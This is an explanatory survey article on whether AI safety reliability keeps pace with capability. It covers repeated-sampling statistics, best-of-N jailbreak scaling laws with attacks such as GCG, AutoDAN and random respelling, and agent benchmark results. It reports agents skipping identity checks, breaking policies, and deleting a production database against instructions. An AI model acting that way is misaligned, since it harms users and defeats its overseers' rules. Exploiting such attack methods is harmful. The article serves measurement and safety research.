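# Does the reliability of safety behaviors improve as fast as task capability?

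## What is being compared, and how

A large language model produces text in response to a prompt. Developers also use such models to build agents, which read files, call tools and work through a job over many steps. Researchers usually judge progress by task capability, meaning how often a model completes the work it is given, and each new generation completes more. Whatever the task, a model should also refuse harmful requests, tell the truth, and follow the instructions and rules set by its developer and user. These are safety behaviors, and for many of them a good average is not enough. A shop can use an agent that handles 80% of refund requests correctly and passes the rest to a person, but not one that keeps customers' addresses private only 80% of the time.

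Whether the reliability of safety behaviors improves as fast as task capability is an empirical question, but the answer also depends on how one defines reliability and measures the rate of improvement, so two people can accept the same figures and still disagree.

### Capability, safety behavior and reliability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading them. Developers normally run each task once and publish the average, called the headline score. The grading rule often covers only the end result, so an agent can pass a task despite behaving unsafely. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller offered the booking reference unasked. The caller was the account holder, so no harm followed, but a stranger who guessed a reference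 could get a booking changed the same way. Such a run raises both the headline score and the violation rate, which is the share of runs in which an agent breaks a stated rule.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three good outcomes of a run. In task completion, the goal is met when the run ends. Policy-compliant completion also requires that every action along the way was authorized. In safe termination, the agent stops or hands over to a person, as its instructions allow. An agent that stops often can therefore do badly on completion and well on safety.

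Refusal rates have a similar weakness. A model that refuses everything never answers a harmful request, so the refusal rate on harmful requests means little without the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests the model refuses. A refusal may also come from a safety classifier rather than the model. Claude Opus 5.5 ships with classifiers that can decline a request, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. A tester who counts every declined request therefore measures the model and its classifiers together.

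Reliability is the hardest of these terms to define. In classical engineering, it is the probability that a system does its job without failing over a stated period and under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that this definition fits AI agents badly because the range of requests is open-ended and conditions shift as the surrounding software, data and users change. There is also no agreement on what counts as a failure when an agent reaches the right outcome by an unsafe route. They instead measure four properties: consistency across identical runs, robustness to rewording and technical faults, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results), and safety, defined only as how much harm the agent's failures do. They exclude deliberate attacks.

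*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability more narrowly, as the chance that every one of several runs of a task succeeds. Capability is the chance that a single run succeeds. This definition of reliability ignores how severe a failure is, but it carries over directly to safety behaviors. One can replace "succeeds" with "refuses" or "keeps the rule" and compare safety behaviors with task performance on equal terms.

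Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate study because current models are far from always being right on realistic agent tasks. They accept that a model that was always right would also be reliable. The case for separate study seems even stronger for refusals, because a model that can complete any task can also complete a harmful one, and greater accuracy does not by itself make it refuse.

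### Why the same prompt gets different answers

At each step, a model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software around the model draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At 1, the software follows the model's probabilities. As the temperature approaches 0, it increasingly favors the most likely tokens, and at 0 it always takes the most likely one. The per-prompt failure probability is the chance that the model misbehaves on one fixed prompt when the software samples a single answer. If a model answers a particular harmful request on 5% of tries and refuses on the rest, this probability is 5%, and a tester who tries the prompt once will most likely record a refusal.

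Setting the temperature to 0 should make a model's output repeatable, but in practice it often doesn't. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) explains how this changes a model's output. A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the batch's size, which varies with load, affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

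The company's engineers asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight Chinese model, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers switched to software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The repeatable version was slower. In a speed test on a smaller model, it took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) still reports the problem, attributes it to the same rounding, and describes the effect as large enough to invalidate benchmark results that ignore it.

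Refusals vary as well. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a mean flip rate between refusing and complying of 19.4% at temperature 1 and 7.8% at temperature 0. Rounding seems to be a minor source of such flips. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) changed only the serving conditions, mainly the batch size, for three small models at temperature 0. Automatic scoring flagged 63 possible flips. Kadadekar read them and judged 17 to be real changes of behavior, which implies a rate of about 0.16%, and attributed the rest to scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a flip. In a rerun of 55 suspect cases, which included ordinary capability questions, the label changed in 22 cases with the standard software and in none with the batch-invariant software. Rounding can therefore cause real flips, but careless scoring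 can produce more apparent flips than rounding does.

Agents have further sources of variation. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran agents that operate a computer's desktop at temperature 0 with batch-invariant software. One of them, OpenCUA, succeeded in 25.9% of single runs but in all three runs on only 18.0% of tasks. Cosmetic changes to the screen and ambiguous instructions could also alter results. Many users cannot choose temperature 0, because reasoning models (those that write out working before they answer) do not offer the setting. Perfect repeatability would not make a model safe either, because a deterministic model that answers a harmful prompt once will answer it every time.

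### Counting repeated attempts

Let *s* be the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* succeed is *s*ᵏ, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. Researchers can't observe *s* directly, so they run the task *n* times, count *c* successes, and estimate these probabilities from *n* and *c*.

| Measure | What it gives the chance of | Estimate from *n* runs |
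|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | one attempt succeeds | *c*/*n* |
| pass@*k* | at least one of *k* attempts succeeds | 1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*) |
| pass^*k* | all *k* attempts succeed | C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*) |
| attack success rate at *N* | at least one of *N* attempts gets a harmful answer | 1 − C(*n*−*h*, *N*)/C(*n*, *N*), for *h* harmful answers |

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items out of *a*, and it is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. The number of runs *n* must be at least *k*, or *N* for attacks. If an agent succeeds in six runs out of ten and *k* is 3, there are 120 ways to pick three runs. All three are successes in 20 of them, so pass^3 is 20/120, or 16.7%. All three are failures in four of them, so pass@3 is 116/120, or 96.7%. Cubing the observed 60% is simpler and gives 21.6% for pass^3, but it overestimates on average, because cubing raises the estimate after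 a lucky set of runs by more than it lowers it after an unlucky one. To score a whole benchmark, researchers average the per-task estimates.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) sums up pass@*k* as "Can retries rescue the task?" and pass^*k* as "Is success consistently reproducible?" The two measures can differ widely for the same system. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report an agent that solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs and about 36% in all ten.

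Attack success rate at *N* is pass@*N* with a harmful answer counted as a success. It is also 1 minus the pass^*N* of refusing. If a model refuses a request in 98 runs out of 100, the estimated attack success rate at 10 is 19%. A table that compares pass@1 on tasks with attack success after many attempts can therefore make safety look less reliable than capability, even when the model is far more likely to refuse on a single attempt than to complete a task on a single attempt.

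Chen and colleagues introduced the pass@*k* estimator in 2021. The other measure, pass^*k*, was introduced in June 2024 by Yao, Shinn and colleagues in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of customer service in retail and air travel. One language model plays the customer, and the agent under test has the company's tools and a written policy. The grader compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state it should have reached. OpenAI's gpt-4o completed 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks, and its pass^8 in retail was below 25%. If every retail task had had the same 61.2% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the successes must have clustered on certain tasks.

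These figures are now out of date, and the early benchmark had flaws. A run could break a rule and still pass, because it was graded on the final state. Other researchers later found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues use only the remaining 26. The agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so some of the variation came from what the customer said.

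Rabanser and colleagues' measure of consistency differs from pass^*k*. For each task, they take the observed success rate *p* and compute (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0 while its pass^*k* rises. One paper could therefore report this change as a loss of reliability and another as a gain, and both would be correct by their own definitions.

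### Three meanings of "as fast"

Suppose that over one year a model's task success rate rises from 40% to 80%, while the share of runs in which it follows a certain rule rises from 99.0% to 99.8%. These figures are invented, but it is easy to imagine a model with a middling capability score and a high safety score.

| Scale | Task success | Rule-keeping | Larger improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 40 | 0.8 | task success |
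| Fall in the failure rate | 60% to 20%, threefold | 1.0% to 0.2%, fivefold | rule-keeping |
| Fall in the odds of failure | 1.5 to 0.25, sixfold | 0.0101 to 0.0020, about fivefold | task success |

Percentage points are a useful measure for someone who wants more work done, since 40 more jobs in every hundred now succeed. They are a poor guide near the top of the scale, where rule-keeping could have gained at most one point. The factor by which failures fall is more useful to someone who has to deal with the failures, since a million runs now produce 2,000 violations instead of 10,000. A third measure is the odds of failure, which are failures divided by successes. The odds barely differ from the failure rate when failures are rare, but for task success they differ enough to reverse the conclusion about which improved more. Any claim that safety lags or keeps pace should therefore specify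 the scale used.

Rabanser and colleagues find only small improvements in reliability over 24 months of model releases. All their metrics run from 0 to 1, so this finding describes absolute changes in score. They also find markedly lower violation rates in the newest models, but when scores are already close to 1, even a large proportional drop in violations raises them only slightly.

A third way to measure speed is the time taken to reach a fixed level of reliability. Suppose each failure rate in the example keeps falling by the same factor every year, which isn't guaranteed. Rule-keeping then reaches 99.99% in a little under two more years, and task success in about seven. But few people need 99.99% reliability on a task. If 99% is enough for the task, but the model may break the rule only once in a million runs, task success reaches its target in under three years and rule-keeping takes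 nearly five. Safety takes longer in this case, even though its failures fall faster, because its target requires a much larger reduction in failures.

Wang and colleagues mention a related measure from capability research, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes on half of its attempts. Because this measure holds reliability at 50% while difficulty grows, we can't infer from rapid progress on it how soon a model will do anything 99.99% of the time.

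### Retries, irreversible acts and adversaries

An agent can often recover from a failed task by trying again. If the tests on a piece of code fail, the agent can rewrite it, and the user sees only the version that works. Many safety failures cannot be undone by another attempt. Wang and colleagues contrast a malformed tool call, from which an agent can recover, with an unauthorized disclosure, which is a safety failure regardless of the final answer. Restoring the agent to an earlier state does not recall a message it has sent, and can make matters worse if the restored agent issues the same payment twice. In one incident that Rabanser and colleagues cite, an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it.

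The difference between task failures and safety violations is one of degree. Milletarì and Kundu note that retries on long tasks use time and computing resources, and many rule violations do no damage. Task failures also vary in severity. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both succeed 80% of the time, but when they fail, one misnames folders and the other permanently deletes documents. They therefore compute risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. They leave safety out of their overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would otherwise get a respectable score.

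Attackers also deliberately look for some safety failures, whereas ordinary users do not look for phrasings that make a coding task fail. An attacker may search for a phrasing that gets a harmful request answered, or use prompt injection, which hides instructions in a web page or file to make an agent that reads it depart from its user's wishes. Retries raise an attacker's chance of getting at least one harmful answer by the same formula as a user's chance of getting at least one good answer, and the attacker can discard the refusals.

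## What repeated trials do to small failure rates

A model that refuses a harmful request 99% of the time may still answer it for someone who asks a hundred times. The chance of this also depends on how the failures are spread over prompts, which an average failure rate does not measure.

### From one prompt to many

Suppose a model fails to refuse a given prompt with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that it refuses all *N* tries is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which is close to exp(−*pN*) for small *p*. This chance falls quickly once *N* passes 1/*p*. If *p* is 1%, the model has a 37% chance of refusing all of 100 tries and a 0.7% chance of refusing all of 500.

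A safety test contains many prompts, and *p* differs from one to the next. The share of prompts that are still safe after *N* tries, often called survival, is therefore an average over prompts:

*S*(*N*) = average of (1 − *p*)ᴺ

The probability that a model refuses all *N* attempts is its pass^*N* for refusing, or 1 minus the attack success rate at *N*, so results about repeated runs of agents carry over to repeated attacks. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) estimates survival with the same formula that agent researchers use for pass^*k*. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) uses one formula to forecast both how many hard problems a model will solve and how many harmful requests it will answer. *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, a 2026 paper on agents, derives pass@*k* and pass^*k* from a single distribution.

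All of this assumes that *p* stays fixed across tries. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly leave out attacks that adapt to earlier answers. An attacker who learns from each refusal can raise *p*, and a forecast based on the early tries would be too optimistic.

### Three models with the same average

Imagine three models that each fail 1% of the time on average.

- In the uniform model, every prompt has *p* = 1%.
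- In the all-or-nothing model, 1% of prompts always get a harmful answer and the rest never do.
- In the mixed model, *p* follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, *α* and *β*, and its mean is *α*/(*α* + *β*). With *α* = 0.2 and *β* = 19.8 the mean is 1%, but about half the prompts fail less than once in 1,000 tries and about a quarter fail more than once in 100.

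The table gives the share of prompts that are still safe.

| Tries per prompt | Uniform | All-or-nothing | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99% | 45% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 99% | 29% |

A benchmark that tries each prompt once gives all three models the same score. Because (1 − *p*)ᴺ is a convex function of *p*, spreading the same amount of failure unevenly over prompts can only raise survival. If the average failure rate is *m*, *S*(*N*) must lie between (1 − *m*)ᴺ, when every prompt has the same failure rate, and 1 − *m*, when each prompt either always fails or never does. With an average of 1% and 100 tries, survival can be anywhere from 37% to 99%. For the same reason, gpt-4o's pass^8 on τ-bench was far higher than it would have been with an equal chance of success on every task.

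Variation in failure rates across requests can also reverse a ranking of models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples per request.

The average failure rate *m* is enough for some purposes. Suppose each try uses a different harmful request, chosen at random. The chance of at least one harmful answer in *N* tries is then 1 − (1 − *m*)ᴺ, however the failures are spread across requests, as Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. A company can therefore use the average over its whole traffic to estimate how many harmful answers that traffic will produce. To estimate the risk from one person who keeps asking for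 the same thing, it needs the distribution of failure rates across requests.

### From a Beta distribution to a power law

In the mixed model, the number of prompts that are still safe falls by a little over a third with each tenfold increase in tries beyond 100. A curve that falls by a constant factor whenever *N* grows by a constant factor is a power law. Feng and colleagues derive this power law from the Beta distribution.

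The Beta distribution gives *p* the density *p*ᵅ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵝ⁻¹/B(*α*, *β*), where B(*α*, *β*) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. To find the survival, one multiplies this density by (1 − *p*)ᴺ and integrates over *p*. The extra factor only adds *N* to the exponent of (1 − *p*), so the integral has the same form as before, with *β* + *N* in place of *β*:

*S*(*N*) = B(*α*, *β* + *N*) / B(*α*, *β*)

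The constant B(*a*, *b*) equals Γ(*a*)Γ(*b*)/Γ(*a* + *b*), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Substituting this gives

*S*(*N*) = [Γ(*α* + *β*)/Γ(*β*)] × [Γ(*β* + *N*)/Γ(*α* + *β* + *N*)]

The first bracket does not depend on *N*. By Stirling's approximation, the second approaches *N*⁻ᵅ as *N* grows. For large *N*, therefore,

*S*(*N*) ≈ *K* × *N*⁻ᵅ, with *K* = Γ(*α* + *β*)/Γ(*β*)

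In the mixed model *K* is about 1.81, and 1.81 × 10,000⁻⁰·² gives the 29% in the table. The parameter *α* alone sets how fast survival falls. A small *α* means that many prompts have a *p* very close to zero, so survival falls slowly. (Feng and colleagues remark at one point that risk grows rapidly when *α* is small, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

If *p* follows a Beta distribution, no prompt has *p* exactly zero, so every prompt eventually fails. That may be wrong where, for example, a filter blocks a request every time. Feng and colleagues also give a version in which some share of prompts never fails, so survival levels off at that share instead of falling to zero.

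They tested the Beta method on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, using three kinds of attack, two models and two automatic graders. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed failure rate straight into 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, was off by 12.0 points. It was less accurate because it assumes that a request with no harmful answer in 100 attempts will never get one. For example, one attack randomly changed letters and capitals in requests to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. By one grader's count, 93% of requests got a harmful answer within 1,000 attempts, while the simple method predicted 77% and the Beta method 89%.

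The same experiments show that *α* depends on the attack as well as the model. On a single attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, random respelling succeeded less often than an attack that adds machine-written text to the request. By 15 attempts respelling was ahead, and at 1,000 the success rates were 93% for respelling and 75% for the other attack. Feng and colleagues therefore describe the fitted values as specific to one combination of attack, model, grader and set of requests.

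### Why the average falls more slowly than any single prompt

The Beta distribution is convenient, but the power law does not depend on it. Researchers had found power laws both when models repeatedly attempted mathematics problems and in the original best-of-*N* attacks, even though (1 − *p*)ᴺ falls exponentially on any single prompt, which is much faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the data, which covered 128 mathematics problems and 159 HarmBench requests. The decline was exponential on each individual problem and request, and followed a power law only when averaged across them.

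This happens because the prompts differ in *p*. After *N* tries, most prompts with *p* well above 1/*N* have failed, while most with *p* well below that have survived. The share that survives is therefore roughly the share with *p* below 1/*N*, so the survival curve shows how *p* is distributed near zero. In the mixed model, for example, about 31% of prompts have a *p* below 1 in 10,000, close to the 29% that survive 10,000 tries.

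Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of *p* near zero behaves like *C* × *p*ᵇ⁻¹ for positive constants *C* and *b*, then for large *N* the survival approaches *C* × Γ(*b*) × *N*⁻ᵇ. They also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average requires a density of this kind. They state both results for the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is nearly equal to survival once most prompts have failed. The Beta distribution is the case *b* = *α*. If *p* is spread evenly from zero upwards, *b* is 1, and ten times as many tries leave a tenth as many safe prompts. If no prompt has a *p* below some positive minimum, survival falls exponentially, as in the uniform model.

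The attack success rate on Llama 3 8B, the only open model in the attack data, rose faster than a power law would allow. Schaeffer and colleagues found that attackers got a harmful answer to every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no cluster of prompts with success rates near zero to slow the rise in the average.

Under this account, the exponent depends partly on the benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common because designers deliberately include problems of widely varying difficulty, and because researchers are more likely to notice and publish a neat pattern. Adding a thousand requests that a model never answers would raise its survival curve without making the model safer.

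Estimating an exponent from the first few tries is also risky. Kazdan and colleagues explain that the points on such a curve are not independent, because they come from the same samples, and that a term that matters little at first can dominate later. Suppose the fraction of prompts that survive *N* tries is 0.9/*N* + 0.1/*N*⁰·¹. Extending a straight line on logarithmic axes through the values at 1 and 10 tries gives a survival rate of 0.5% at 1,000 tries. The true rate is 5%, nearly all of it from the second term.

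### A dispute over large numbers of tries

Researchers disagree about what happens to survival when *N* grows into the thousands. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong attack changes the form of the law. They consider the highest chance of a safe answer that any prompt comes close to having. If it is 1, some prompts are almost perfectly safe, and survival follows a power law. If an attack pushes it below 1, even the safest prompts fail at some minimum rate, and for large *N* survival is proportional to

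*N*⁻ᵛ × exp(−*μN*)

where *v* is the power-law exponent and *μ* is the negative logarithm of that highest chance. The exponential factor becomes important once *N* passes about 1/*μ*. If the safest prompts fail on 1% of tries, this happens at around 100.

Halder and colleagues found a power law when they tested Llama models and OLMo, a family of open research models, without an attack. When they added text produced by GCG or AutoDAN, two methods that search for wording that breaks refusals, they found the exponential factor as well. A model that they call GPT-Turbo-4.5 kept to a power law under attack, while the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did not. If this held in general, stronger models would gain more against persistent attackers than their single-try averages suggest. But these are only two models from different companies, and they differ in safety training as well as capability.

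Biroli rejects both the fixed exponent and the crossover to exponential growth in attack success. In this argument, which borrows from the physics of glass, each prompt has a barrier *E* that an answer must cross to become harmful, with *p* = exp(−*E*). The barriers follow a normal distribution across prompts, so *p* is log-normal. This distribution has fewer prompts with *p* very close to zero than any power law, so survival falls increasingly steeply on logarithmic axes. The exponent gradually rises, eventually in proportion to log *N*, and more slowly when the barriers vary more.

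Biroli attributes the crossover to the size of the dataset. In a benchmark of *P* prompts, survival *S*(*N*) is an average of *P* exponentials. When *N* is large enough, only the most resistant prompt still contributes much, and *S*(*N*) becomes that prompt's exponential divided by *P*. Any finite benchmark without an unbreakable prompt must eventually show this single-exponential decay, whatever the model. Biroli checked this by drawing random subsets of prompts. Each subset followed the predicted curve until its most resistant prompt dominated the average, which happened at a larger *N* in larger subsets.

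Halder and colleagues agree with Biroli on the arithmetic but disagree about what an unlimited supply of prompts would contain. Halder and colleagues hold that a strong attack leaves no nearly perfect prompts to find, while Biroli holds that a larger benchmark would contain safer prompts and postpone the exponential decline. Biroli's subsets are good evidence for the second view under random perturbations. However, Biroli's model explicitly excludes attacks such as GCG and AutoDAN, which Halder and colleagues used, so the dispute over those attacks remains open.

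The evidence against a fixed exponent is stronger. Biroli fitted the log-normal law to five open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The attack added random noise to the model's numerical representation of the prompt. Biroli set the amount of noise separately for each model so that a typical prompt failed on roughly 1% to 5% of tries. The fits used at most 100 noisy variants of each prompt. Biroli then ran 10,000 new variants of each of 400 prompts on two of the models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and compared the results with the fits' forecasts.

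Beyond the fitted range, the log-normal forecasts of survival were off by an average factor of about 1.2 for both models. Feng and colleagues' Beta method, fitted to the same range, was off by factors of about 1.6 and 1.9. On the 7B model, the measured exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 tries to 0.89 at 3,000. No single prompt accounted for more than half of the survival in that range, so the size of the dataset does not explain the rise.

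The test has limits. Biroli's fit used 300 answers to each of the 100 variants, or 30,000 answers per prompt, which is more than the 10,000 in the test. The test therefore checked a forecast from few variants to many, not from a small sample of answers to a large one. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, worked from 100 attempts per request. Biroli did not run the 10,000-variant test on the Llama and Gemma models or on any frontier model.

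Measured failure rates also depend on the grader. On the same answers from the 3B model, a grader called Granite marked 4.4% as unsafe and HarmBench's grader marked 0.3%. Biroli labeled 500 answers by hand without seeing the graders' labels, and estimates from them that 14% of the answers Granite marked were harmful, against 79% for HarmBench. On the 20 most resistant prompts, 2 of the 97 answers that Granite alone had marked were harmful. Granite wrongly marked about 1.4% of all answers to those prompts. Even if a model never gave a harmful answer, a grader with that error rate would record three quarters of prompts as broken within 100 tries, and measured survival would fall exponentially. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the success rate for 50 requests after 100 answers each was 50%, 80% or 100%, depending on the grader.

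Biroli therefore repeated the test with HarmBench's grader, and then again counting only answers that both graders marked. The log-normal law still forecast better than the Beta method, with errors below 8%. But under these stricter labels, between 5 and 43 of the 400 prompts never failed in 10,000 tries, and for such prompts one can only put an upper limit on *p*. In a separate run on 200 HarmBench requests with the stricter labels, 86 or 135 never failed in 1,950 tries. Every method forecast about equally well there, so the data can't show which law is right when failures are that rare.

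### What training can change

Suppose training divides every prompt's *p* by ten, so that the average failure rate also falls tenfold. It then takes ten times as many tries for the same share of prompts to fail, because a prompt's chance of getting through *N* tries without a failure depends almost entirely on the product *pN*. The gain at a given number of tries depends on how much *p* varies across prompts. In the uniform model, the share of safe prompts at 100 tries rises from 37% to 90%. In the mixed model, the share at 10,000 tries rises only from 29% to 45%, which was its share at 1,000 tries before the training.

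Training can also reduce the average failure rate without helping at all against a very persistent attacker. Suppose that training the mixed model lowers every *p* above 0.1% to exactly 0.1% and leaves the other prompts unchanged. The average failure rate falls about seventeenfold, from 1% to 0.06%. At 100 tries, the attack success rate drops from 30% to 6%. At 10,000 tries, it is 71% both before and after training, because a prompt with *p* = 0.1% is almost certain to fail by then and the more resistant prompts have not changed. Since the measured improvement depends on the number of tries, a claim about how fast safety improves has to state that number as well as the scale.

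Conversely, if training turned the uniform model into the all-or-nothing model, the average failure rate would stay at 1% while the share of prompts still safe after 100 tries rose from 37% to 99%. Biroli's fits to measured data also show that two models with the same average failure rate can differ widely after many tries. With Granite as the grader, the fitted values imply an average failure rate of about 5% for both Qwen models, but after 100 tries about 3% of prompts would still be safe on the 3B model and about 37% on the 7B model. These figures don't show which model is safer, because Biroli used different amounts of noise on them and most of Granite's alarms were false.

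The fits also suggest that safety training changes both the average and the spread. For the 7B Qwen model before instruction tuning, the typical prompt had a *p* of about 49%, and prompts one standard deviation apart differed by a factor of 1.4. After tuning, the typical *p* was about 1.2% and the factor was 5.8. Biroli concludes that for a given typical barrier, a wider spread protects less well against a few tries but better against many. This holds if the aim is to keep as many prompts as possible safe, but a wide spread is undesirable if the prompts with the lowest barriers are also the most dangerous.

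*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) reports a related result for capability, based on a simple linear model trained on examples with varying amounts of noise. The share of examples the model still gets wrong after *k* attempts follows a power law, and more training data steepens it until the exponent reaches a limit set by the noise. Further training then reduces failures by a roughly constant factor but no longer changes the slope. Levi found similar behavior in simulations, image labeling and school mathematics, but did not study refusals. For refusals, a steeper curve would be worse for safety, because the extra attempts help the attacker.

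## Agents run repeatedly on the same tasks

Someone who hands routine work to an agent needs it to do the work and follow the rules every time, whereas an attacker needs only one harmful answer. Researchers test this consistency by giving an agent the same tasks several times. Two large studies also checked each run for broken rules, which allows a fairly direct comparison of task success, repeatability and rule-following.

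### Fifteen models from 2024 to 2026

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench left after error-checking, and GAIA, whose 165 questions require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In their protocol, each agent attempts every task five times under normal conditions. In further runs, OpenAI's GPT-4o rewords the instructions in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of a hurried user. These runs also include tool calls that fail with a probability of 20% and changes to data fields and date formats. After each task, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checks the record of the run for violations.

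The researchers turn these runs into twelve scores between 0 and 1. Four measure consistency: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same. Three measure robustness to rewording, faults and changed formats. Three measure predictability: calibration (whether confidence matches the success rate on average), discrimination (whether confidence is higher on the tasks the agent gets right) and the Brier score, which combines the two. The last two measure safety: compliance is the share of runs without a violation, and harm severity covers only the runs with one. The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and leaves out safety.

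Accuracy climbed steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think the difference may come from the tasks' structure, since a reworded request to an airline agent still leads to one of a few valid tool calls, while a reworded GAIA question can lead to a different search.

Of the twelve scores, calibration and compliance improved markedly, outcome consistency hardly improved, and discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Two of Google's cheaper models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, came out 13 months apart. On GAIA, the newer model's confidence matched its overall success rate more closely, with calibration rising from 0.63 to 0.79. But its confidence was a worse guide to which tasks it would fail, with discrimination falling from 0.77 to 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Rabanser and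 colleagues suspect that developers train deliberately for calibration and safety, but they can't confirm this because the companies keep their training methods private.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The suggested reason is that larger models know more ways to do a task, so their runs vary more.

### Rule-keeping and consistency, model by model

The research group publishes its results on a public dashboard, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The table below uses the dashboard's *Provider* page for Google and the pages *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The accuracy and compliance scores there all match whole numbers of runs out of 78, which implies three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not five. With three runs, a task adds 1 to the outcome consistency total if all runs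 agree and 1/9 if they don't. One can therefore calculate the number of tasks with mixed results from the consistency score, and from that the number the agent passed every time, though sometimes only as a range.

| Model and release | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Runs with a violation, of 78 | Tasks passed in all three runs, of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 50 (64%) | 1 to 3 |
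| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 71.8% | 0.66 | 9 (12%) | 12 to 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, April 2025 | 59.0% | 0.73 | 11 (14%) | 10 to 12 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 4 (5%) | 12 or 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 82.1% | 0.79 | 5 (6%) | 18 or 19 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 5 (6%) | 18 or 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 80.8% | 0.86 | 2 (3%) | 19 |

Outcome consistency rose only from 0.76 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.83 for GPT-5.5, because the number of tasks with mixed results fell only from seven to five. But the number of tasks that the agent passed every time rose from at most three to at least 18. Claude 3 Haiku was consistent mainly because it failed consistently, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far better agent, was less consistent. So although consistency has hardly improved, users can depend on recent agents for more tasks than before.

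The overall score has a similar weakness. GPT-5.5 gets 0.89, and Claude 3 Haiku gets 0.70, although Haiku failed four runs in five and broke a rule in nearly two thirds of them. Haiku can score this high because safety doesn't count towards the score, and because robustness compares an agent's accuracy under altered conditions with its own accuracy under normal ones, so an agent that is equally weak in both can score well. The finding that reliability rose little is partly due to this scale, on which a very poor agent already gets 0.70.

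In these figures, rule compliance kept pace with task accuracy on one scale and improved faster on two others. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 59 percentage points and compliance by 58. Task failures fell about fourfold and rule violations tenfold. The odds of failing a task fell by a factor of 15, and the odds of breaking a rule fell by a factor of 26.

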